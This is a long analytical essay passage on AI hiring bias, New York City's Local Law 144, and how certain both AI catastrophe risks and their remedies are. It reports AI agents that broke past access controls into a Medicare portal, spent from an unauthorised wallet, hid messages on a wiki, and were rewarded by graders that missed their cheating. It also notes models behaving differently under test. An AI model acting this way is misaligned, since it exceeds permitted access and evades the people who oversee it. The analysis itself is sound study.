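For example, if texts about Black people average 3 on the scale and texts about white people average −1, the midpoint is 1. The method sets every applicant's position to 1 and leaves the other numbers unchanged. The model can then no longer use that scale to tell the groups apart, although it might still pick up information about race in some other form.

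This reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every test, and usually to below 1%. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, although Karvonen and Marks had found the scale using different texts that stated race and gender more directly. However, it lowered scores on a standard general-knowledge exam for language models by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

The internal method clearly worked better in these tests, but they covered only four open models, whose inner workings anyone can change. An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet usually can't make such changes and would need the developer to make them. The tests also compared only Black with white applicants and men with women, and most left out the job description, which a real employer would normally provide. Realistic details had already made one remedy fail after it did well in simple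 tests, so the internal method needs testing in a working recruitment system before an employer relies on it. Newer models have also replaced the commercial ones in the study and may show larger or smaller gaps.

### New York City's hiring law

An employer has little reason to fix a hiring tool if it doesn't know that the tool is biased. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has placed three main duties on employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools. They must pay an independent auditor to test each tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

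The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. None of the three duties requires an employer to drop or correct a tool with a low ratio. The law could still reduce discrimination if publicity shames employers into acting, as it seems to have done with facial analysis, or if applicants use the figures to sue. Either way, employers would have to publish accurate audits.

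In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review concluding that the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025 was "ineffective". City staff had looked at the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors looked at the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors also called the city's public hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department responsible.

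These 17 problems are not confirmed violations, and several could involve the same company. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists the issues involved, including the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors and whether companies had posted the results properly. Timko and Schmidt's consultancy sells bias audits and DLA Piper advises employers, so both have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement, but their accounts agree on the main figures. The sample came from lists of companies that had already published an audit, so it cannot show how many employers ignored the law completely.

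The city replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it relied mainly on complaints to detect violations, and few would have reached the department even if many employers were breaking the law. Most of the test complaints did not reach the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

The city fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of bias audits. Citing limited resources, it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about or to investigate why it received so few complaints. Enforcement therefore still relies on complaints, which is the weakest part of the system because applicants seldom know enough about an employer's software to complain about it.

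The Comptroller examined enforcement, not hiring decisions, so we still don't know whether bias audits make hiring fairer when employers carry them out properly. To find out, the city would need to check whether impact ratios improve after employers publish them, preferably by comparing those employers with ones the law doesn't cover. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. The study could provide better evidence about the harm, but it would test the remedy only if it also compared outcomes with and without bias audits.

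Illinois has chosen a more direct remedy. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), amendments to the state's human rights law that took effect in January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use it. The ban applies to discrimination itself rather than to paperwork, but the state still has to detect violations, which New York City had trouble doing.

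### How strong is the evidence on each part?

Five selected cases cannot show how often remedies succeed. We know about such cases because somebody studied a remedy and published the result, so striking successes or embarrassing failures may be overrepresented. The remedies also had different aims, from choosing patients more fairly to narrowing a gap in error rates, so counting how many "worked" would mean little.

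The table grades how much we know about each part of a case, so strong evidence on delivery can mean strong evidence that delivery was poor.

| Case | Evidence on the problem | Evidence on the remedy | Evidence on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital algorithm (mostly history, 2019–2025) | Strong, but from one medical centre | Moderate that patient selection becomes fairer; the analyses did not cover patients' health | Weak: projections and tests on stored data |
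| Facial analysis (history, 2017–2024) | Strong for errors on photographs | Moderate: gaps shrank on the first test but remained large on some later ones | Strong: all three named companies released new versions |
| Correcting Smart Check (history, 2023) | Strong that many investigations were needless | Moderate that the correction failed in live use; chance may explain some of the new bias | Moderate: a short live pilot, probably with the wrong threshold |
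| Withdrawing Smart Check (history, 2023) | Moderate that the model was biased and no better than caseworkers | Certain to end the model's errors; weak on the net effect | Strong: the city went back to caseworkers |
| Language models that screen applicants (2025) | Moderate: clear gaps, but in simulated hiring | Strong that instructions are unreliable; moderate that internal changes work | Weak: no test in a working recruitment system |
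| Local Law 144 (2023–2025) | Moderate that hiring tools can discriminate; weak on how often they do | Weak: the audit did not measure hiring outcomes | Strong that enforcement was poor |

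## How certain are the problem and the remedies in AI catastrophe work?

There has never been an AI catastrophe, so nobody can check remedies for one the way an auditor can check whether a corrected hiring tool still favours one group. People who work on AI catastrophe have to rely on forecasts, smaller incidents and tests of today's systems, which provide much more evidence about the problem than about the remedies.

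### Where the probabilities come from

Deaths caused by today's AI are little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there have been too few of these deaths to establish a trend. A trend would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current AI, and people are worried about future AI.

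Many estimates therefore rest on an argument broken into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used six, from whether anyone can build highly capable AI agents by 2070 to whether humanity's permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying these gives about 5%, an estimate he later raised to over 10%.

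Carlsmith's result depends heavily on judgment. He put 40% on safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and 40% on a failure growing until humanity lost power for good. Changing both figures to 10% would lower the total to 0.3%, and changing both to 80% would raise it to 21%.

Forecasters do differ by about that much. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) put it at 0.38%, and months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Some well-known people give figures above 90%.

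Part of the disagreement may be about which number to report. Someone might think there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 30%. Their most likely figure is 0.1%, but their average is about 3%, so two people with these same beliefs could give answers 30 times apart. A priority calculation based on expected value needs the average, even though this person thinks the true risk is probably much lower.

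In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should not use such numbers. They object to forecasts of distant, unique or rare events in systems that are not purely physical. Unlike an asteroid's path, which follows from physics, an AI catastrophe would depend on what companies and governments do. Skill at such forecasts is also very hard to test, because a forecaster who says 0.1% and one who says 3% will both look right as long as nothing happens. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and think restricting AI development would probably make the danger worse.

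One reply is that if nobody can forecast the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. Such tracking works for questions that resolve within a few years. A good record on those is some reason to trust a forecaster's judgment about catastrophe, but it doesn't test the catastrophe forecast itself.

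Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no government should treat 3% as a measurement, but a government that refuses to use a number still has to judge how likely a catastrophe is. They observe that governments have to prioritise and don't worry much about alien invasions, and a government can defend that choice only if it thinks an invasion is very unlikely. The eightfold gap between the two medians also matters less than it seems, because 80,000 Hours treats a 30-fold difference between two problems as a close call.

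### Misbehaving agents

Evidence about some of the earlier steps appeared in 2026. OpenAI began publishing cases of misbehaving AI agents after the July hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it had published 19 by 16 October. In one, a government website blocked a request from an internal model, which then got past the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model completed a task by making a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Both models raised the question of ethics in their written reasoning and then went ahead.

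The best-known case began on 18 June, when an OpenAI model researching healthcare costs got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI described these as aggregate statistics and internal file names. *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) adds that neither side had found any sign of access to patients' records. The prime minister also said the model had written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September.

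The delay may be more worrying than the breach, because a developer that can overlook a break-in for two months could also overlook something worse. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing old training and testing records, and told the Australian government on 10 September in an email to a public inbox. Forlini found the same pattern in most of the 19 cases.

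These cases show that capable agents sometimes do things their developers did not authorise. They don't show how often, because a count of 19 can't give a rate without the number of times the agents ran. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects that the word "rogue" treats software as if it were a person and obscures the real issues. The objection is partly fair, since most of the agents seem to have been trying to finish the tasks they had been given. But Moody also describes agents that used an old German-language wiki as a message board and imitated its administrator's username with a lookalike Cyrillic letter. Developers would have reason to worry about that behaviour even if they didn't call it "rogue".

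The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, suggests that agents learn this behaviour in training. An automated grader rewards an agent for completing a task, and if the grader misses the cheating, it rewards that too. In the hospital case, OpenAI's grader did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. On this account, the agents learned to get past obstacles because they were rewarded for it, without any wish for power.

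How much such incidents should raise someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on how surprising they would have been if the risk were small. Someone who starts at 10%, and thinks the incidents had a 90% chance of happening in a world heading for catastrophe and a 60% chance otherwise, should raise their estimate to about 14%. Someone who thought the incidents almost impossible in a safe world should raise their estimate much more.

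### Faster AI research

Rapid progress would leave developers less time to correct misbehaviour before their systems became far more capable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

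METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. The main published measurement is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4.

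Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling of the pace of progress would imply. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better methods. If each normally accounts for half of progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so output grows with the square root of labour, and tripling output takes nine times as much labour.

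Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that the necessary increase in labour was 4 to 9 times at the start of the acceleration and is perhaps 10 times now, because good ideas get harder to find. If better AI keeps multiplying researchers' labour, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. With a labour exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the output would take about five times the labour instead of nine. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

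METR's estimate surprised some people who already took the risk seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. For anyone who shared his expectation, the estimate is stronger evidence than the incidents.

The table sets this evidence against Carlsmith's six steps.

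| Step | What the evidence of 2026 adds |
|---|---|
| Developers can build highly capable AI agents | Strong support: agents already do long tasks, and progress has sped up |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | Little, since companies were already selling agents |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | Some support: a leading developer's models misbehaved, and its graders sometimes missed it |
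| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage | Weak support: agents gained access nobody had given them, mostly to finish a task, and did little known damage |
| The failure grows until humanity permanently loses power | No direct evidence, though faster research and late discovery make it easier to imagine |
| That loss would be a catastrophe | None, because this is mainly a question of values |

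Certainty about the problem has therefore risen, but unevenly. The later steps still rest almost entirely on argument, and someone who doubted them in 2025 has not yet seen a clear reason to change their mind.

### How well do safeguards work?

The broadest assessment of safeguards is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs and dozens of governments support. A 2025 update to the report found better techniques for training safer models and monitoring their outputs, but said that it was "often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harms". The 2026 edition reached a similar conclusion. According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, technical safeguards are improving, but attackers can still get around them, for example by hiding instructions in text that a model reads. Models that anyone can download are especially vulnerable.

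The 2026 edition also warns that models can behave differently when they are being tested, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. This weakens the most natural evidence that a safeguard works, which is good behaviour in tests. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its misbehaviour rate is about 0.3%. That calculation assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. If the model can detect a test, 1,000 clean results may be very weak evidence of how it behaves outside testing.

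Even if a model never misbehaved in testing, its true rate of misbehavior could still be too high. At a rate of 0.3%, for example, a model that carries out a million tasks a day could misbehave 3,000 times a day. Most of these failures would be trivial, but a safeguard against catastrophe has to prevent the rare serious ones.

OpenAI's response to its incidents shows how hard it is to judge a remedy even on today's models. The company blocked models from reaching the live internet during training and testing, strengthened its security, improved its grading and monitored more of its agents' activity. The internet block should prevent models in training or testing from carrying out another break-in like the one in Australia, as long as it holds. It can't protect against agents that customers use, many of which need the internet to be useful. A fall in reported incidents wouldn't show that the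 other changes had worked either, because OpenAI found most of the cases months after they happened, so agents might be behaving better or their recent misbehavior might not have been found yet.

To count as a remedy for catastrophe, a safeguard also has to work on future systems. For example, a training method that halves misbehaviour in current models might have a 40% chance of working equally well on much more capable ones and, if it does, a 50% chance of being adopted by every leading developer. If the kind of misbehaviour it prevents accounts for 30% of the total risk, the method removes 3% of the total risk in expectation (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3). Researchers can measure the first figure in a laboratory, but the other three are judgments that more experiments on current models would improve only a little.

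Much of what people call safety work does not directly change any of these figures. Evaluations and incident reports mostly add to certainty about the problem, and they reduce the risk only if somebody can act on them and does. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

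METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, which could have produced evidence about the remedy. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion. The public now has an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving but no independent figure for how much of its computing power goes to safety.

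### Software flaws and slow repairs

The model that got into the Medicare portal did so by making the server run instructions sent through a public page. The remedy in cases like this is well understood, because a correct repair to the software closes that way in for both human and AI attackers, but getting enough repairs made is hard.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, uses the company's strongest models to find flaws in important software. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, reviews the results up to 2 November. The project had 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic listed 7,349 in a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives Garrity's breakdown of the findings in the ledger.

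| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the findings, excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings. Since early September, the project had added nearly 12,000 findings, while the ledger had gained only 15 fixes.

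The actual repair record is better than the review suggests. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the review against Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws that maintainers have repaired, whether or not they replied to the report. That is about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported. The count leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft make to their own products, and many of the reports were only weeks old. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain some of the review's harsh tone. But even at 12%, repairs are far behind discoveries.

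The first bottleneck is checking the reported flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but could review only about 6,000 by hand. It has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which leaves the checking to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports. He found that 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones, while nine still needed a decision.

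AI could also write the repairs, but its repairs were not reliable in mid-2026. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of the time to repair six serious flaws under various conditions. Few repairs closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Some passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. Newer models may do better, but someone would still have to check their work.

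Results from smaller projects suggest that confirming flaws before reporting them helps get them fixed. Cornelißen's team found 120 flaws in 15 projects and confirmed each one before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He is describing his own work, and 120 reports are much easier to handle than 5,000. Still, the comparison suggests that adding people to confirm and repair the flaws already in the ledger would achieve more than adding another 10,000 unchecked findings.

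It is unclear how much harm faster repairs would prevent. Garrity counted 442 published flaws that Anthropic had helped to find and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. It is even less clear how much faster repairs would help prevent a catastrophe, because they make it harder for an AI system to break into other computers but do not change what it would do once inside.

### From the size of the stakes to a priority

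A supporter of AI catastrophe work might argue that preventing extinction should come first because extinction would be immeasurably bad and AI has some chance of causing it. Like the legislator's argument for Scared Straight, this argument doesn't address whether the remedy works.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the most famous statement on AI catastrophe, a single sentence that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement includes no remedy and gives no reason to think one exists.

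Gamma-ray bursts are explosions in space that could in theory wipe out much of life on Earth if one happened close by. The harm would be as large as the harm feared from AI, but hardly anyone would call preventing it a global priority, because nobody could stop the explosion. The 2023 sentence about AI sounds more reasonable because people build AI and could presumably build it differently. Its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also suggests that remedies are possible, since vaccines and arms control have reduced those dangers. These premises are unstated, and each needs its own evidence.

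The sentence does not show that the signatories conflated certainty about the problem with certainty about the remedy. It was written to attract as many signatures as possible, so it leaves out most of what they believe, and many of them had spent years working on remedies. It could also be a call to look for remedies. As Williams conceded about research on disease, the size of a harm is a better reason to look for remedies than to fund any particular one. A reader conflates the two kinds of certainty by treating the sentence as sufficient grounds for a specific law or grant.

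In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), 80,000 Hours argued separately that the risk is serious, that few people work on it and that more work could reduce it. It estimated that only about 400 people worldwide were working directly on the problem. It described lines of technical and policy research and judged the problem moderately tractable, but said that it was highly uncertain and that other people's assessments varied enormously.

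This case separates certainty about the problem from certainty about the remedy, but it offers little evidence that the remedies work. It relies largely on the field being young and having many ideas left to try. That is a good reason to expect some progress, but it comes close to substituting neglectedness for evidence that a remedy works. Since 2022 researchers have shown they can change how current models behave, but in the 2026 incidents these methods did not stop a leading developer's agents from breaking into other people's systems.

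Large stakes lower the standard a remedy has to meet. Suppose that $100 million spent on bed nets would save 20,000 lives, at $5,000 each. With about 8 billion people alive, spending the same amount on preventing extinction would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by 2.5 in a million. If that chance is 2%, the programme has to remove only 1/8,000 of the risk. Counting future generations would lower the threshold much further.

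A supporter of the programme might reasonably believe that it meets such a low threshold. But no experiment could distinguish a programme that removes one part in 8,000 of the risk from one that removes one part in 8 million, which would do a thousandth as much good as the nets. The stakes determine how effective the programme needs to be, but they are not evidence that it is that effective.

High stakes can't show that a programme helps at all, because they magnify any harm it does as much as any benefit. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to make advanced AI safer. The company has since funded a great deal of safety research, but METR also found that AI research there was moving at about twice its former speed. Anthropic may have lowered the risk of catastrophe if competitors copy its safeguards, or raised the risk if its main effect has been to make them hurry.

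## Do critics of AI catastrophe work confuse the two?

The 2023 statement on extinction named no remedy. Many of its critics began from harms AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests and biased hiring, and concluded that those harms should come first. Whether they confused certainty about the harms with certainty about the remedies depends on how they justified that conclusion.

### A test for conflation

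A text confuses certainty about a problem with certainty about its remedy if it argues for where extra effort should go using only the existence or size of present harms, with no reason connecting those harms to that conclusion. The reason could be that some remedy would work, or it could be an appeal to rights, responsibility or urgency.

Suppose a columnist writes that hiring software rejects qualified women, and that the next $1 million should therefore go to fighting biased software instead of preventing extinction. She is conflating certainty about the problem with certainty about the remedy. She would avoid this if she added that audits have made such software fairer, or that employers owe every applicant equal treatment, because either would be a reason to move the money. Her argument could still be bad, since the claim about audits could be false and the appeal to fairness might persuade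 nobody.

Adding that catastrophe is very unlikely would not help her, because a low probability is a reason to spend less on preventing it but doesn't show what to fund instead. Even if the chance were zero and the $1 million should all go elsewhere, a donor would still need evidence about remedies to choose between bed nets and hiring software.

Some texts that mention remedies only assert that one exists, while others could give evidence, such as a trial or a before-and-after measurement. That makes four groups: texts that mention only a harm, texts that assert a remedy, texts that give evidence for one, and texts that argue on grounds other than expected benefit.

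### "We can mitigate these risks now"

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher and two AI researchers, answered the statement on the day it appeared. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* argues that other AI risks are as important as extinction and much more urgent. They write that AI is already doing concentrated harm, and that it will worsen inequality and help governments and companies restrict freedom. They add that "We can mitigate these risks now" without waiting for an unpredictable scientific advance.

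That is a claim about remedies, so Lazar and colleagues do not confuse certainty about a problem with certainty about its remedy. It is also a useful kind of claim, because it compares what people can do about present and future harms. But they offer no evidence for it. They give no example of a harm that somebody has reduced, and "mitigate" could mean removing 1% of a harm or 90%.

Lazar and colleagues also object to the remedies for catastrophe. They think the regulations proposed by the industry leaders who signed the statement would further cement those leaders' power. The objection is relevant because side effects count against a remedy, but the article includes no particular rule and no estimate of the damage.

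Their most interesting suggestion is that one remedy could serve both problems. They want institutions that reduce existing risks and also prepare society for new ones, and they ask why anyone would trust us to handle future AI if we neglect the harms we already have. If they are right, work on present harms deserves credit for both effects. In the earlier comparison, the remedy for problem A was worth 20 units and the remedy for problem B was worth 50. If A's remedy also did a tenth as much against B as B's own remedy, it would be worth 25. To be worth more than B's remedy, it would have to do more than 60% as much against B. An office that audits hiring software might teach a government something about controlling far more capable systems, but probably not enough to reach 60%.

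Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, made a similar claim more briefly. She told Matteo Wong of The Atlantic in June 2023 that the "sci-fi narrative" about AI "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start working on today". She may have meant only that people know where to begin, but "tractable" normally implies that the work would achieve something. Her remark includes no evidence for this, but she had better grounds than most for saying it, because she had led the 2019 re-test of facial-analysis products, which found much smaller gaps in error rates after a public audit.

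Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers made the case at greater length in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023. They write that researchers have documented present harms rigorously and that "potential solutions have been proposed". Their examples of harm are facial recognition that tracks people and images of events that never happened. For solutions, they cite the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI and a set of recommendations from the World Economic Forum, which they describe as calls to action. A declaration, like the proposal for Scared Straight, shows that people want to reduce a harm, but not that anyone has managed to.

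The critics do better when they compare remedies. Some people worry that a superintelligent AI could manipulate humans into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. Richards and colleagues reply that the obvious response is to tackle the manipulation scammers already carry out with AI. Organisations use training and software against phishing (messages that trick people into revealing information such as passwords), and they could invest in similar defences against manipulation by AI. Richards and colleagues say that predicting a superintelligence's tactics "doesn't offer concrete mitigation strategies or regulatory steps".

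This argument is about intervention certainty, but it is incomplete. They don't say how well anti-phishing training works, and it might fail against a manipulator much more skilful than a human scammer. They also choose an easy target, since predicting a superintelligence's tactics is only a small part of AI catastrophe work. Monitoring an AI agent's activity is also a concrete measure, though nobody knows how much it lowers the risk of catastrophe.

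Like Lazar and colleagues, they discuss the side effects of remedies for catastrophe. For instance, limits on releasing AI models openly might help keep a dangerous system under control, but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

But Richards and colleagues leave out remedies when they describe how priorities are calculated. In a utilitarian analysis, they write, the importance of an outcome is the loss it would cause multiplied by its probability, so an infinite loss outweighs everything else. They object that people do not set priorities this way. They could also have objected that the calculation is incomplete, because a donor needs to know how much of the risk a particular project would remove. That objection would fail if the loss were truly infinite, since a project with any chance of preventing it would have infinite expected benefit. But the death of everyone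 alive is a finite loss, and a project that does nothing to prevent it has no expected benefit.

The summary that opens Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) lists threats ranging from job losses to security dangers and says that managing them will mean "taking on the concentrated power of the AI industry". Even if that step is necessary, it may not be sufficient, so we still don't know how likely the effort is to succeed. The summary also doesn't rank present harms above catastrophe, so it is a weak example of the reasoning at issue.

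### "Because they are real"

Joy Buolamwini, who carried out the Gender Shades research on facial analysis, wrote the sentence that looks most like confusing the two. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (2023), she calls existing systems that cause demonstrated harm "more dangerous than hypothetical 'sentient' AI systems because they are real".

Taken alone, that sentence involves a confusion between how certain a problem is and how large it is. Present harms could be larger than the expected harm from catastrophe, but being real doesn't make them larger. The sentence contains no claim about remedies.

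Buolamwini does name some remedies elsewhere in the piece. Governments could ban lethal autonomous weapons, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has long urged. Companies that say they fear extinction could decline to release the tools they fear. She also wants people at risk from AI to join the campaign for fairer systems. But most of her examples concern software that denies someone a loan, a home, a job interview or medical care, and she offers no specific remedy for those. She says her concern is "whether we could address them" in a way that spreads the burdens of AI more fairly, so she leaves open whether we can.

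Her piece does not confuse certainty about a problem with certainty about its remedy, because she argues from urgency and fairness. She writes that false arrests and wrong diagnoses need attention now, and that people who are already marginalised face the greatest risk.

She could also have given evidence of a remedy. She cites Gender Shades to show that leading companies sold biased products, but leaves out the improvement she and Raji later measured. In an interview, she has pointed to Facebook's deletion of a billion faceprints, around the time of a $650 million settlement, as a sign that scrutiny can bring change.

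Alex Hanna, a research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender come closest to confusing the two. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they list wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software, among other harms. They call the danger of extinction imaginary. They conclude that policymakers should rely on "solid scholarship that investigates the harms and risks of AI", and that sound policy based on it will keep the focus on not hurting people with the technology.

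In public-health terms, Hanna and Bender ask mainly for type 1 evidence and expect good policy to follow from it. They don't say which policy would reduce wrongful arrests or wage theft, or why it would work. They do call the AI companies' voluntary promises "toothless", so they presumably want binding rules. They also warn that trustworthy sources will become harder to find the longer synthetic text spreads, but this appeal to urgency covers only one of the many harms they list.

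The critics' reasoning is sounder if we take them to be asking only for research. But they say that many of these harms are already well established, and for any that are, testing remedies would help the victims more.

### Rights and timing

Some critics put present harms first without arguing that this would do the most good. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch (2025), which investigates how governments and companies use algorithms. They take long-term risks seriously but favour a "rights-first, participatory, and evidence-led alternative" to expected-value reasoning. In their view, benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. They also object that multiplying a 1% chance of extinction by countless future generations makes every present concern look trivial, even though the 1% is only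 somebody's opinion.

Someone who reasons from rights can put a documented harm first without having to claim that a dollar spent on it does the most good. The charge of confusing certainty about a problem with certainty about its remedy therefore fails against Müller and Spielkamp, whether or not their view of rights is correct.

Even so, people whose rights are at risk need remedies that work. Müller and Spielkamp describe AlgorithmWatch's own work, which includes methods for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights and investigations of working conditions and discrimination, but they give no evidence that this work has reduced any harm. The only result they report about a remedy is useful but negative. AlgorithmWatch studied language models around elections in Germany and Switzerland and found that safeguards against misinformation did not effectively protect regional candidates.

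The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) advises policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on "more urgent AI risks", but it barely says what those risks are and names no remedy for them. Its main premise is that AI with general intelligence seems remote, which leaves plenty of time to work out how to align it. It also recommends continuing to study misalignment in today's models, partly because the results might help with more capable ones later.

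In support, it cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also says there is "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents are close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary technician. That claim is now outdated, because METR found in 2026 that AI is substantially speeding up research at Anthropic. Present harms might still deserve most of the effort, but it is no longer safe to assume that work on preventing catastrophe can wait.

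For anyone who wants to do the most good, urgency also depends on having a remedy. If a harm does 100 units of damage a year and a remedy would prevent a tenth of it, each year of delay allows 10 units of avoidable damage. If the remedy doesn't work, delaying it adds no damage, however urgent the harm is, though looking for a better one may still be urgent.

### Sorting the texts

The table gives each text's main group and any other grounds it offers.

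| Text | Short quotation | Main group | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Bender | "solid scholarship that investigates the harms and risks of AI" | Harm only, on a strict reading | A hint of binding rules; urgency for one harm |
| Lazar and colleagues | "We can mitigate these risks now" | Remedy asserted | Urgency; concentrated power |
| Raji, in The Atlantic | "tractable areas that we could start working on today" | Remedy asserted | None in the remark |
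| Richards and colleagues | "potential solutions have been proposed" | Remedy asserted | Low probability of catastrophe; side effects of regulation |
| Jacobin (opening summary) | "taking on the concentrated power of the AI industry" | Remedy asserted | None in the summary |
| Buolamwini | "because they are real" | Grounds other than expected benefit | Remedies asserted, mostly for weapons |
| Müller and Spielkamp | "rights-first, participatory, and evidence-led alternative" | Grounds other than expected benefit | Remedies asserted |
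| Brookings | "more urgent AI risks" | Grounds other than expected benefit | Low probability of catastrophe soon |

No critic in the table belongs in the "remedy evidenced" group. Only Hanna and Bender arguably confuse certainty about a problem with certainty about its remedy. A much more common weakness is asserting that remedies exist without showing that they work.

The answer depends on how strict the test is. If we count Hanna and Bender's hints as a claim about remedies, none of the eight confuses certainty about a problem with certainty about its remedy. If we require evidence that a remedy would reduce a present harm, all eight fail, though that standard would be unfair to Müller and Spielkamp, whose argument rests on rights.

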